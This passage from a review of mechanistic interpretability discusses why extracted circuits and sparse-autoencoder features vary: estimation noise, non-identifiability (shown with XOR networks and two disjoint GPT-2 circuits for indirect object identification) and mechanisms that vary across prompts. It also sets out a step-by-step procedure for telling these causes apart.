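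The image results are harder to interpret as evidence about the model. On the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the full model is right 7 per cent of the time and the certified circuits 94 per cent, so they disagree on at least 87 per cent of the images, whereas a faithful account of the model would reproduce its mistakes. The accuracy measure also tests each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100 per cent.

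In the circuit for digital watches, the certified components responded to watch faces, while many of the components the procedure left out responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues call hands and wrists spurious cues. They may be irrelevant to what a watch is, but if the classifier uses wrists to recognise watches, a circuit without them is a less faithful explanation of the classifier.

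Voting can also remove parts the circuit needs. Suppose either of two connections is enough for the task, and each extraction keeps one of them at random. Each connection gets about half the votes, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes both and the certified circuit fails. Makou and colleagues' strict core may have failed for this reason, since requiring agreement in only three of the five conditions restored almost all of the performance.

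*CIRCUS* (2026) extracts circuits under many settings and sorts connections into core, contingent and noise by how often they appear, which keeps information that a single threshold discards. The frequencies depend on which settings the researcher includes, so a connection can be core in one family of settings and contingent in another.

### Many correct accounts of one small network

Two interchangeable connections are a simple case of *non-identifiability*, in which no amount of evidence can narrow the possible explanations to one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for it without sampling noise by using networks small enough to list every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

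They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. When they interpreted each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, they found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

For example, suppose a single unit holds a + b, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes OR if a researcher counts any value above 0.5 as "on", and AND if the researcher counts only values above 1.5. Both readings fit every input, and both are covered by saying that the unit holds a + b. Some of the rival interpretations may therefore be partial descriptions of the same activity. Méloux and colleagues count the rival interpretations as incompatible because they propose different algorithms.

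Interchange interventions did not identify a single explanation. For just two candidate algorithms, 159 ways of matching the algorithm's steps to the network's activations had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and these included matches for both algorithms. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Choosing the simplest circuit did not identify a single explanation either.

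These networks have only four basic inputs to explain, so it is unsurprising that many explanations fit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. After finding one circuit for indirect object identification, they searched for a second, penalizing reuse of the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each chose the right name every time when all connections outside it were set to zero.

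This proves that two different circuits can get a perfect score, but not that GPT-2 normally uses both. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about the same as guessing between two names. The removal took out only 96 of the second circuit's connections. Either those 96 are essential, or the second circuit does the task only when the rest of the network is turned off. A search that adjusts tens of thousands of connections until the task succeeds may build a working mechanism that plays little part in the intact model.

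Whether non-identifiability matters depends on the claim. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who wants to predict or control a model may be content with any explanation that lets them do so. But a researcher who claims to have found the only route to an answer needs to rule out alternatives.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

The same problem affects the features that researchers use to build explanations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched each feature in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in the other. Each feature has one set of weights that detects it and another that writes it back into the activations, and they counted a feature as shared if both sets closely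 aligned with its counterpart's.

For Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of about 131,000 features were shared. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42 per cent of about 33,000 were shared. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia 160M, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

The language model was the same throughout, so a change in its mechanism cannot explain the difference. Longer training increased the overlap, which suggests that some of the variation comes from incomplete training. But autoencoders with more features overlapped less. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives one useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

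Features that appeared in only one autoencoder had lower description scores on average, but many were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when the feature was active. That description can be accurate even though another seed produces no such feature. But an accurate description doesn't show that the model uses the feature, since autoencoders trained on random networks also produce features that are easy to describe.

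Consistency also depends on the type of autoencoder. An older design, which penalises the total size of the active features, gave more consistent results than a newer one that allows a fixed number of features to be active at once. But an autoencoder dividing up the activations the same way each time is not evidence that the model uses that division.

### Models with a known circuit

Testing an extraction method on a model whose circuit is already known can show whether the method makes mistakes. A program called Tracr builds such models by translating a simple algorithm directly into the weights of a transformer, but these weights look very different from those that ordinary training produces. *InterpBench* (2024) therefore trains transformers to follow a known circuit while keeping their weights and activations closer to natural ones. The training uses interchange interventions to tie each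 step of the algorithm to its intended place in the transformer.

If a method finds a different circuit each time it is run on a model built to use a particular circuit, some of those circuits must differ from the intended one, and noise is a likely cause. If it reliably finds the intended circuit but finds varying circuits in an ordinary model, noise is less likely to be the cause, though the ordinary model may be harder to analyse.

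Chen and colleagues object that these benchmarks assume one correct circuit and penalise any other circuit that does the same task. The objection is weaker when training has confined the computation to one part of the model, because a circuit elsewhere would misdescribe how that model works. But a method's success on such a model does not show that ordinary models also have only one circuit. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

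### Telling the causes apart

Circuits can differ because the scores are noisy, because several circuits describe the model equally well, or because the model uses different mechanisms on different prompts. Each cause predicts a different pattern:

| Cause | With more prompts and exact scores | When tested on another condition's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation noise | Circuits become more alike | Accurate circuits still work |
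| Several equally good descriptions | Circuits can stay different, even within one condition | Circuits still work |
| A mechanism that varies | Circuits become alike within a condition but not between conditions | Circuits fail |

Suppose that a model can copy a name through either of two heads, and both are active on every prompt. A circuit with only one of them works on all prompts, whichever head it contains. If the model instead uses one head for short prompts and the other for long ones, the circuit for short prompts will fail on long ones. A researcher can separate the causes as follows:

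1. Check that each circuit reproduces the model's answers on its own prompts, with only its own connections active. Leave out any circuit that does not.
2. Extract circuits repeatedly from fresh samples of the same condition, using larger samples and, where possible, exact scores. Differences that disappear were noise.
3. Test each remaining circuit on the other conditions, and compare its answers with the model's on each prompt. Use a task with two known routes to confirm that the test can detect a real difference.
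4. If different circuits all work, remove each one from the intact model, then remove both. If the task survives either removal but not both, the model has two routes available.

Even if the circuits become identical in the second step, other good circuits may exist, because a method can consistently find the same one. Finding the others takes a deliberate search, such as one using Chen and colleagues' penalty on overlap. In the last step, a second route may become active only after the first is removed, as in the Hydra effect, so the researcher should also measure what each route contributes before removing either.

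*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 on other versions of the task. When EAP kept 5 per cent of the connections, the circuit found on the basic two-person prompts had a faithfulness score of only 0.07 on those same prompts, while a circuit found on prompts with filler scored 0.33 on them. The first circuit fails on its own prompts, so its failure on other versions is not evidence that GPT-2 handles them with a different mechanism.

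Many of the circuits in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* would also fail the first step, so their instability doesn't show that the models have several mechanisms. Makou and colleagues' circuits pass it in the four larger models. They also work across conditions, which is evidence against a mechanism that varies with word frequency. But the study used only three samples of the same size for each condition, so we can't tell how many of the differences would disappear with larger samples.

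The mechanism itself may still vary in other tasks. Makou and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues, who traced a separate circuit for each prompt in indirect object identification. The circuits fell into families that matched the prompts' wording, including the order of the names. If the families reflect different mechanisms, a circuit averaged over all the prompts will change with the mix of wordings, even when every score is exact. Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one family works on another family's prompts, so the families could also be different descriptions of one mechanism.
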